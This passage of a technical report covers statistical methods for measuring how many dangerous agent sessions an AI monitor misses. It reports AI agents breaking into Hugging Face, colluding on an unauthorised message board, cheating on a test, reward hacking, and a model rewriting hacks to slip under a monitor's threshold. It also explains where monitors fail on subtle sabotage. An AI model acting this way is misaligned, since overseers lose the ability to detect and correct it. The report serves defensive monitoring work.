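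The calculation changes if some harmless sessions look dangerous to all three reviewers. If just 1 in 10,000 does, the panel mislabels about 100 sessions. The monitor's apparent sensitivity falls to 40% if it flags only 1% of those sessions, and rises to 89% if it makes the same mistakes as the panel. Reviewers who discuss a case before voting may correct each other's oversights, but they may also follow the most confident member, so they should record their own verdicts first.

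Panels take a lot of reviewer time, but the developer can use them where errors matter most. A single reviewer can label the whole sample, and the panel can reread only the sessions that this reviewer labelled dangerous. In the running example there are 1,100 of these, which would take each panel member about 550 hours. The second reading corrects most of the cases where the first reviewer labelled a safe session dangerous, but it can't find dangerous sessions that the first reviewer labelled safe.

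Rechecking only the sessions on which the monitor and the reviewer disagree biases the results in the monitor's favour, because nobody looks again at the dangerous sessions that both missed.

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect sources by a fixed rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of dangerous sessions, mislabel 1 in 1,000 harmless ones as dangerous, and make errors independently of each other and of the monitor.

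| A session counts as dangerous if | Dangerous sessions labelled correctly | Harmless sessions mislabelled | Monitor's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| either reviewer says so | 99 | 1,999 | 4.7% |
| both reviewers say so | 81 | 1 | 79% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree loses 19 dangerous sessions. The estimated sensitivity is still nearly correct if those sessions are as hard for the monitor to catch as the others. In practice, the lost sessions are probably the subtle ones, which the monitor also tends to miss, and the estimate would then be too high.

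A composite standard can include sources other than opinions. For example, a developer could combine a reviewer's verdict with logs of which files left the company's network, or with a program that checks whether an agent changed its own scoring code. The monitor's own verdict can't be one of the sources, because that would bring back incorporation bias.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

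Latent class models dispense with the reference standard. They treat the truth as an unobserved category, dangerous or harmless, and look for the base rate and error rates that would best explain the raters' pattern of verdicts. For two raters, the model predicts that

share of sessions that both flag = p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

where p is the base rate, s₁ and s₂ are the raters' sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates. Similar equations give the shares that only one rater flags and that neither does.

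Two raters sort the sessions into four groups, but the four shares must add up to 100%, so there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that the problem becomes solvable if both raters judge two populations with different base rates, such as coding agents and customer service agents. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own base rate, which makes six of each. Three raters and one population also work, with seven numbers and seven unknowns.

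Hui and Walter's solution needs two assumptions. Each rater must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, which is doubtful because populations with different base rates usually also have a different mix of cases. The raters' errors must also be independent. Among harmless sessions, for example, one rater must be no more likely to raise a false alarm when the other does.

Even a slight departure from independence matters when the behaviour is rare. Two independent monitors like the one in the running example would both flag 64 of the dangerous sessions and, by coincidence, about 100 of the harmless ones. If their false alarms had a correlation of only 0.01, they would both flag about 200 harmless sessions. The model attributes any overlap beyond coincidence to real danger, so it would wrongly attribute the extra 100 or so harmless sessions to danger, which is more than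 the 64 dangerous sessions both monitors caught.

Larger shared errors can lead the model to estimate the wrong thing entirely. Imagine three monitors with similar training, and two ways in which they might err together:

- **Shared false alarms.** Among the harmless sessions are 1,000 of authorised security testing. Each monitor independently flags 80% of these, just as it flags 80% of the 100 dangerous sessions, and 1% of everything else. The model concludes that there are 1,100 dangerous sessions and that 8% of each monitor's flags are real. The truth is 100 dangerous sessions and a precision of 0.7%.
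- **Shared misses.** Each monitor independently flags 90% of 60 dangerous sessions, but treats the other 40 exactly like harmless ones. The model concludes that there are 60 dangerous sessions and that each monitor catches 90% of them. The truth is 100, of which each catches 54%.

In both cases the model fits the verdicts perfectly, so the developer couldn't detect the error by testing the fit. Adding a fourth or a tenth monitor with the same error patterns would leave the fit just as good and only make the wrong answer look more certain. Statisticians can add terms to the model that allow for correlated errors, but the verdicts alone can't show whether 1,100 sessions are dangerous or 1,000 of them merely look dangerous to every monitor.

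Monitors built on language models may make the same mistakes for several reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same text, often give them similar instructions, and sometimes train one on another's output, as Anthropic did for self-assessment. Adding another rater therefore helps most if it works differently from the others. One example is a program that checks network logs, though it would miss sabotage confined to the company's own code.

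## How can missed cases be estimated with a limited budget for review?

The number of dangerous sessions needed to measure a monitor's sensitivity comes from the standard formula for a proportion:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

where s is the sensitivity and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs 246 dangerous sessions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, random review would have to cover about 2.5 million sessions to find that many. At half an hour each, this would take one person more than 600 years of working time. Even a margin of 10 points requires 62 dangerous sessions, or about 620,000 random reviews.

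Checking the flagged sessions finds most of the dangerous ones with much less reviewing. In the running example, the 10,079 flagged sessions include 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the other 20 are scattered among 989,921 unflagged sessions. Once reviewers have confirmed the 80 catches, estimating the sensitivity to within 5 points requires narrowing the number of misses to between about 14 and 27. A simple random sample would have to include about two thirds of the unflagged sessions to do this.

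A developer can get more from each review by choosing the sessions carefully, or by combining the reviews with the monitor's verdicts on the unreviewed sessions. Choosing carefully helps more when the behaviour is rare.

### Reading the most suspicious unflagged sessions

Suppose the developer has 2,500 hours for review, enough to check 5,000 unflagged sessions, and that 15 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest suspicion scores, just below the threshold. A simple random sample of 5,000 unflagged sessions would contain 0.1 misses on average, and 90% of such samples would contain none.

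Stratified sampling divides the sessions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. If reviewers read 4,000 of the 10,000 high-score sessions and 1,000 of the other 979,921, they will find about 6 misses in the high-score group. They have read 40% of that group, so each miss they find represents 2.5 in the group, and the estimate for the group is 15 misses.

The general method is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952:

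estimated misses = sum of 1/π over all the dangerous sessions found

Here π is the probability that the session is selected for review. The Begg and Greenes correction is the special case in which every unflagged session has the same π. The estimate is right on average as long as every session has some chance of selection.

If reviewers find 6 missed cases in the high-score group and none elsewhere, the estimated sensitivity is 80/95, or 84%, close to the true 80%. The estimated number of misses in the high-score group is also fairly stable, usually falling between 5 and 25.

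The low-score group is the main source of uncertainty. If 1,000 reviews there find no misses, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 2,900 misses in the group. Each miss found there counts as 980 in the estimate, and the sample has about a 1 in 200 chance of including one of the group's five misses. If it does, the estimate jumps to about 1,000. Otherwise, the group adds nothing and the estimate is around 15. Over repeated samples, the estimates average to the correct total of 20.

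### Dividing the reviews between groups

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of reviews so that the estimate varies as little as possible. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is the share of it that is dangerous. For the two groups here, Neyman's rule gives 744 reviews to the high-score group and 4,256 to the low-score group. The low-score group gets more because it is so large that its five misses add more uncertainty than the 15 in the high-score group.

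| Division of 5,000 reviews | Misses found, on average | Standard deviation of estimated misses | Misses still possible in the low-score group if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.1 | 63 | 590 |
| 4,000 high-score, 1,000 low-score | 6.0 | 70 | 2,900 |
| 744 high-score, 4,256 low-score | 1.1 | 37 | 690 |

None of these designs gives a useful estimate of the total number of misses, because every standard deviation is larger than the true number. Putting 4,000 reviews in the high-score group finds 60 times as many misses as a simple random sample but estimates the total slightly less precisely. It is the best choice for a developer who mainly wants examples of what the monitor overlooks. A developer who wants an upper bound on the number of misses would do better to put most reviews in the low-score group.

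Neyman's rule also requires knowing the share of dangerous sessions in each group, which the reviews are supposed to reveal. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible for this reason and divide the reviews in proportion to group size. In the running example, that would give the high-score group only 50 reviews, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a simple random sample.

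The guess about where the misses are may also be wrong. If only 5 of the 20 misses were in the high-score group, reviewers would find about 2 there and estimate 5 misses, so the sensitivity would appear to be 94%. This could easily happen, because a monitor that is misled by an agent's reasoning, as in the Mythos 5 case, may give the session a very low score.

It is therefore safer to base the groups on something other than the monitor's own score, such as a different monitor's score or a record of which agents had access to passwords. The best grouping uses a condition that the dangerous behaviour requires. When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, its first scan kept only the 2% with signs of internet access. If that scan was reliable, the other 98% could not contain a break-in over the internet, and nobody needed to sample them. Quiet sabotage has no such requirement,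 because an agent can put a flaw into code with the same access it needs to write the code properly.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each session its own chance of selection instead of dividing sessions into groups. The developer draws n sessions from the N unflagged ones, choosing session i with probability qᵢ at each draw, and calculates

estimated misses = (1/n) × sum of 1/qᵢ over the dangerous sessions drawn

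If every session has the same probability of selection, this is ordinary random sampling. Ideally, harmless sessions would have no chance of selection and dangerous ones would have equal chances, but that would require already knowing which sessions are dangerous. In practice, developers give sessions with higher suspicion scores a higher probability of selection.

A dangerous session with a very low score is very unlikely to be selected, but it gets an enormous weight if it is. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the weights by drawing part of the sample uniformly. If a fifth of the 5,000 draws were uniform, each dangerous session found would represent at most 990 misses. This is close to the weight of 980 in the low-score group above, because in both designs only 1,000 reviews cover the sessions that nobody suspects.

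Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined the two methods by forming groups and using importance sampling within each. They tested this on classifiers whose errors they already knew, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. The table shows the number of labels a simple random sample would need for the same precision, divided by the number the method needed. A figure below 1 means the method did worse than random sampling.

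| Data and error rate | Labels | Groups only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination was never worse than random sampling in these tests, even on the breast cancer data, where the scores were a poor guide and importance sampling alone did slightly worse. But it was not always the best method, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro show mathematically that it can do worse than either of its components. On the handwritten digits, a method that updated the probabilities after each batch of labels did better than the combination, with a gain of 10.3 from 100 labels and 12.8 from 1,400. A developer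 that reviews sessions every week could likewise update its probabilities after each review.

These gains are worthwhile but too small to solve the problem. A sixfold saving would reduce 2.5 million reviews to about 400,000. The lowest error rate in the tests, 0.44%, is more than 200 times the share of dangerous sessions among unflagged sessions in the running example. Larger savings are possible when errors are rarer, but only if the scores are good at identifying the monitor's misses, which are by definition sessions it scored too low.

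### The elusion test in legal discovery

Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. There may be millions of documents to search, so lawyers use keyword searches or software to decide which to review and discard the rest. They check the discarded documents with an elusion test, which ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes as a random sample of everything the lawyers don't plan to review or hand over. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic discovery, and TAR is technology-assisted review.) The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to widely used review software, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile".

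American courts take elusion testing seriously. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and carry out the test. According to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, another court recommended the test for keyword searches.

An elusion test can work well when relevant documents are reasonably common. Suppose that 1% of a million documents are relevant, and that the software finds 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. The discard pile then contains 2,000 relevant documents, and a random sample of 5,000 documents from the pile will contain about ten of them. If it contains ten, the 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity runs from about 69% to 89%. In the running example, where the behaviour is a hundred times rarer, a sample of the same size would contain 0.1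 misses on average. ACEDS notes that random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer.

The elusion rate is also easy to misread, because when the behaviour is rare, even a monitor that caught nothing would have a low rate. In the running example, that rate would be 0.01%, compared with 0.002% for the monitor being tested. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends sampling all documents instead of just the discarded ones, partly because knowing how common relevant documents are makes the elusion rate easier to interpret.

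ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can also make a search look more complete than it is. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged, both relevant and irrelevant. For a monitor, this means rechecking some of the flags that reviewers dismissed. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10 of the 80 real catches, the whole system would have caught 70 of the 100 dangerous sessions, or 70%. An elusion test that correctly estimated 20 misses would put the figure at 70/90, or 78%, because it would not count the 10 dismissed sessions.

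### Working backwards from the number of flags

A developer could also try to estimate the total number of dangerous sessions from the number of flags and then subtract the confirmed catches. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, to help epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

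The numerator is the share of sessions flagged minus the false-positive rate. In the running example, this is 1.0079% − 1%, or 0.0079%. Dividing by Youden's J, 0.79, gives the correct base rate of 0.01%.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one greatly changes the result.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated dangerous sessions per million |
|---|---|
| 0.9899 | −27 |
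| 0.9900 | 100 |
| 0.9901 | 227 |

To estimate the number of dangerous sessions to within 50 of the true 100, the developer would have to know the specificity to within 0.004 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take about 24 million sessions known to be harmless, so reviewing all one million sessions would be far less work. Even knowing the specificity exactly wouldn't be enough, because chance variation in the number of false alarms gives the estimate a margin of error of about 250 sessions per million.

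An error in the assumed sensitivity matters much less. If the developer assumed 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 100 to 114. But the formula takes sensitivity as an input, so a developer can't use it to measure sensitivity.

Reviewing the flagged sessions removes the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on the monitor's specificity. If reviewers confirm 80 catches and the sensitivity is 80%, the estimated number of dangerous sessions is 80/0.8, or 100. But this estimate is only as reliable as the test used to measure the sensitivity.

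### The revival for AI judges

Researchers revived the Rogan-Gladen formula in 2025 and 2026 for language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often report the share of answers a judge marks correct as if the judge made no mistakes. A judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

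Lee and colleagues use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, put these estimates into the formula, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations of the judge just described, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated without correcting for the judge's mistakes almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the errors cancelled out.

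The method needs human labels, which a developer could instead use to estimate the accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and none was good enough to beat direct estimation. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

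When the behaviour is rare, a judge has to be far better than this. Under their condition, the corrected estimate in the running example has about 160 times the variance of an estimate based on the human labels alone. The monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.005% for it to be worth using in this way.

Reusing one set of human labels for several models saves work but is risky, because a judge may be much better at grading some models than others (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction based on shared labels confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order. A developer who measures a monitor's error rates on one agent and applies them to its successor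 takes the same risk.

Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, since the formula divides by J and becomes unstable when J is small. This check is sensible for common behaviour but would miss the problem in the running example. The monitor's J is 0.79, higher than either judge's in Fiedler's mathematics and biology tests, yet the corrected estimate is unstable because the false-positive rate is 100 times the base rate.

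### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines a large number of machine verdicts with a small number of human labels. It starts with the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, then subtracts the monitor's average error in a random sample that people have reviewed:

base rate = share flagged overall − (share flagged in the sample − share dangerous in the sample)

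The developer doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity separately. A refined version, PPI++, adds a number λ that controls how much the monitor's verdicts count:

base rate = share dangerous in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

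Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is more precise still. They also used the methods to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

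Their simulations covered base rates from 10% to 90%, but their variance formulas also apply to rarer behaviour. The table uses these formulas to compare ways of estimating the number of dangerous sessions in the running example with 5,000 reviews. In the last row, Neyman's rule assigns 837 reviews to flagged sessions and 4,163 to unflagged ones.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate (true number: 100) |
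|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,790 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,410 |
| PPI++ | 141 |
| Random reviews alone, ignoring the monitor | 141 |
| Reviews divided between flagged and unflagged sessions | 75 |

The original version of prediction-powered inference makes the estimate ten times less precise, because the noise from the monitor's false alarms far outweighs the information from its real catches. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ, the weight given to the monitor's predictions, to 0.008, which means it almost ignores the monitor. Using the monitor to choose which sessions people read works best, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of 75, which is very large when the true number is 100.

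Combining human labels with the monitor's verdicts helps much more when the misconduct is common. Of the public sessions Transluce examined, 34.7% contained overselling. If a monitor detected overselling with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, PPI++ would make 1,000 human labels about as informative as 3,300 without the verdicts.

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference: the labelled cases can have a different base rate from the sessions in use. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% while varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed correct on average. A developer could therefore use a labelled set in which half the sessions were dangerous, which would bias prediction-powered inference. But the monitor's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets, and they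 often change when the mix of cases does.

Methods that guarantee a monitor's miss rate stays below a set limit also need real dangerous sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate below a chosen level on average. The examples must come from the same source as the sessions being monitored. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the formula requires at least 19 dangerous examples, even if the monitor catches them all. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 19 by random review would mean checking about 190,000 sessions.

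### When many sessions belong to one incident

All the calculations so far treat dangerous sessions as independent cases, but the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were far from independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a single research prototype.

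Agents that share a model, a task and a plan will probably write similar things in their reasoning, so a monitor that misses one is likely to miss many of the others. Statisticians express this through the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of sessions in the group, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on any two of them. If ρ were only 0.1, the 1,300 transcripts would provide about as much information as 10 independent cases. If the monitor flagged 80% of the transcripts, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, compared with 2 points if they were independent.

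Even that margin covers only the monitor's performance on more sessions from the same incident. The 1,300 transcripts are closer to a single case as evidence of how it would perform on the next incident, with a different model and a different plan. A developer who bootstraps a confidence interval should therefore resample whole incidents instead of individual sessions. Fiedler likewise resamples whichever unit matches the design of the evaluation.

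Clustering affects which incidents a random sample of individual sessions reveals, though not how many misses it finds on average. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 sessions chosen at random from a million. If 1,300 of the million sessions came from one incident, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them (99.8%). If only four did, as in one of Anthropic's four incidents, the chance would be 2%. A modest random sample is therefore likely to reveal a large outbreak that the monitor has missed completely, but unlikely to reveal an agent acting alone.

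A developer who finds one missed session should look for others from the same agent, user or message board. This is an efficient way to find more misses, but the related sessions can't be weighted as if they had been randomly sampled. Suppose one randomly chosen low-score session leads reviewers to 19 related ones. Giving each of the 20 a weight of 980 would produce an estimate of 19,600 misses. The correct weight depends on the chance that the random sample would include at least one of the 20. With 1,000 low-score reviews that chance is about 2%, so the 20 sessions together represent about 50 incidents of the same size, or 1,000 misses.

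Investigating an incident thoroughly can also be expensive, even when AI does most of the reading. Hall and Thompson report that investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent about $400,000 on AI use to analyse the transcripts and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board.

### Estimating how often the model misbehaves

In 2026 several groups of researchers sampled new outputs from the model in ways that make failures more frequent, instead of looking for rare misconduct in past sessions. They then calculated how often the failures would occur normally. If a developer knew how many dangerous sessions to expect, it could compare that number with the monitor's confirmed catches.

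Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid a certain failure. In their main example, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to compare two secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failures, so simple counting gives only an upper limit. ALE has three steps:

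1. Compare the model's word probabilities before and after the safety training, and reverse the change until failures become common.
2. Scan different strengths of reversal, without labelling any outputs, to find one where failures should be frequent but not yet close to universal.
3. Label about 1,000 outputs at that strength, count the failures, and calculate from their probabilities how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength. Then follow that trend back to the normal model.

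In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at the chosen strength. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including some tests of failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

The last step assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line, which is sometimes wrong. One estimate was five times too high and another was about an eighth of the true rate. The main alternative is to reweight the amplified failures by how likely the normal model is to produce them, as in importance sampling. This was often more accurate, but it was far off when the amplified model failed in different ways from the normal one. For one task with a true failure rate of about 1 in 8,000, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of that rate.

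Kim and colleagues searched for the inputs that make models fail by giving three models many variants of the same school mathematics problems. The failures were heavily concentrated in particular values. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values led to failures and sampling those more often, they reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But they left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to observe, because the method needs some failures to learn from. The most dangerous behaviour may also be too rare to observe.

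In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the normal model. They pause it at intervals as it writes, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. For a toxic story ending with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With a poor guide to which partial answers were likely to end in failure, the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

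This method's samples remain usable if the definition of a failure changes. When the researchers widened their definition of a toxic story, methods that had concentrated on the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%. Developers are likely to need to change their definitions, since incidents keep revealing kinds of misconduct they had not thought of.

These methods all need an automatic way to recognise a failure, such as a known answer, a program that tests the code or a classifier's score. No such check exists for sabotage. The methods also estimate failure rates for short answers to particular prompts, whereas an agent's session can involve hundreds of actions and respond to events that no test reproduces. To predict the number of dangerous sessions in real use, a developer would also have to know how often each kind of situation arises.

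Even if a developer could apply these methods to agents, an estimate within a factor of three would be too imprecise to measure a monitor's sensitivity. If there were actually 100 dangerous sessions, the estimate could be anywhere from 33 to 300. With 80 confirmed catches, the calculated sensitivity could then be anywhere from 27% to an impossible 240%.

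## What should a validation study of a monitor report?

A developer that reports a sensitivity of 80% may have measured it on a random sample of real sessions that experts reviewed blind, or on a hundred blatant attacks that the monitor's designers wrote. Readers can't tell which unless the developer also publishes how it ran the test. Medical journals had the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests, and researchers responded with a checklist for authors and a set of questions for readers.

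### Two tools from medicine

Researchers and journal editors published the STARD checklist (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) in 2003 and expanded it to 30 items in a 2015 revision. Authors who follow it report how they recruited participants, and whether they took a random sample, every eligible patient in turn, or whoever was convenient. They give the test's threshold and say whether they chose it before seeing the results. They state whether the people who read the test knew the diagnosis, and whether those who made the diagnosis knew the test result. They also include the full table of test results against diagnoses, confidence intervals, and a diagram of what happened to every participant. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items for tests that use AI.

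Reporting has improved slowly since STARD appeared. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues found that diagnostic studies from 2012 reported about 15 of the original checklist's 25 items on average, up from about 12 in 2000. Other changes in medical publishing may explain some of that increase. Journals can refuse papers that ignore the checklist, but AI developers mostly publish on their own websites.

QUADAS-2 (2011) is a set of questions that reviewers of medical studies use to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Other papers have cited it more than 12,000 times, according to *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025). Each of QUADAS-2's four domains has a counterpart for monitors.

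| QUADAS-2 domain | Question about a medical study | Question about a monitor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers take a random or consecutive sample? | Did the test sessions come at random from everything the agents ran, or did testers construct or pick them? | Spectrum bias |
| Index test | Did the researchers fix the threshold in advance? | Did the developer fix the monitor's instructions and threshold before seeing how it did on the test sessions? | A threshold that suits only the test set |
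| Reference standard | Was the diagnosis likely to be right, and did doctors make it without knowing the test result? | Could the reviewers recognise the behaviour, and did they judge without seeing the monitor's verdict? | Wrong labels, incorporation bias |
| Flow and timing | Did every patient have the same reference examination soon after the test, and did the analysis include them all? | Did people read unflagged sessions too, and did the developer count refusals and crashes? | Verification bias |

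A validation study should report the dates of the monitor's test and the review, along with the version numbers of the monitor and the agent, because the developer may replace either one before the review. In medicine, timing matters because a disease can progress between the test and the diagnosis, whereas a stored session doesn't change while it waits for a reviewer.

The QUADAS group published QUADAS-3, the successor to QUADAS-2, in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, its four domains are participants, index test, target condition and analysis. One change that suits monitors well is that reviewers now judge each estimate separately rather than the study as a whole. A monitor study might take its false-positive rate from real traffic and its sensitivity from synthetic attacks, and the first figure could be sound even if the second was not.

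Reviewers also begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, so that they can compare the actual study with it. The ideal trial of a monitor would use a huge random sample of everything the agents ran, faultless reviewers who read all of it blind, and a threshold the developer fixed beforehand. This is impractical when 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous, but a developer that describes the ideal trial can then list where its own study fell short.

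### A model report

The table below reports invented results for three months of the running example. Reviewers read all the flagged sessions and a sample of 5,000 unflagged ones. They sampled unflagged sessions with high suspicion scores more heavily.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Sabotage, unauthorised access or disabling of oversight, under a published rubric; one verdict per session |
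| Versions and dates | Agent version 4 and monitor version 2, July to September |
| Share monitored | 1,000,000 of the 1,050,000 sessions in the computing logs (95.2%); the rest ran on local setups |
| Threshold | A score of 70, fixed in June on the previous quarter's sessions |
| Refusals | The monitor refused to judge 140 sessions; all 140 count as flags |
| Sample | All 10,079 flagged sessions; 744 of the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores; 4,256 of the other 979,921 |
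| Weights | 1 for flagged sessions, 13.4 for unflagged high-score sessions, 230 for the rest |
| Reference standard | One expert read each session, and two more reread every session the first called dangerous; the majority decided |
| Blinding | Reviewers saw flagged and unflagged sessions in random order, without scores or explanations |
| Check on reviewers | They recognised all 60 planted sessions, so they could still be missing up to 5% |
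| False-positive rate on real traffic | 1.00% (95% interval 0.98% to 1.02%) |
| Precision | 0.8% (0.6% to 1.0%) |
| Sensitivity on real sessions | 86% (8% to 99%) |

The counts behind the last three rows need a table of their own, because a reader who has them can recalculate everything else.

| | Found dangerous | Found harmless | Unread | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 0 | 80 |
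| Unflagged, high score | 1 | 743 | 9,256 | 13 |
| Unflagged, low score | 0 | 4,256 | 975,665 | 0 |

In the usual two-by-two table, the results are 80 catches, 9,999 false alarms, an estimated 13 misses and 989,908 harmless sessions that were not flagged. The estimated sensitivity is 80/93, or 86%. The true sensitivity is 80%, but the developer cannot know this.

Reviewers read 15,000 sessions but found only one miss, so the interval for sensitivity runs from 8% to 99%. Up to about 850 misses could remain among the low-score sessions and another 75 among the high-score ones, in which case the monitor catches only 8% of dangerous sessions. If the miss that reviewers found is the only one, sensitivity is 80/81, or 99%. A developer may be reluctant to publish such a wide interval, but if it leaves the interval out, readers will take the 86% for a measurement.

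Other kinds of test case give more precise figures, so the report should include them in separate rows.

| Source of test cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sessions, weighted | 80 of an estimated 93 | 86% | 8% to 99% |
| Employees' reports | 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% |
| Past incidents not used to adjust the monitor | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Blatant synthetic attacks | 475 of 500 | 95% | 93% to 97% |
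| Subtle synthetic attacks | 175 of 500 | 35% | 31% to 39% |

The synthetic attacks have the narrowest intervals but are the cases least likely to represent real use. The developer should not pool them with the other cases, because the average would depend on how many of each kind the testers wrote.

Anthropic's tests of a monitor it uses during training show why it is useful to report separate figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the monitor reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. Anthropic then had a model rewrite detected hacks over several rounds, reading the monitor's reasoning between rounds, and about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because a model in training never sees the monitor's reasoning. With both figures, readers can decide how much weight to give each.

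### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI examined in 2026 what developers had published about their offline monitoring of internal agents. It found information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge from it how well either company's monitoring works. It recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
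2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. report the delay between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they fear, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

Following the second and third recommendations can greatly change how reliable a monitor appears. Suppose the developer in the running example sends its 1,000 synthetic attacks through the system it uses every day, in which automated filters determine which flags people see.

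| | Blatant attacks | Subtle attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sent through the system | 500 | 500 |
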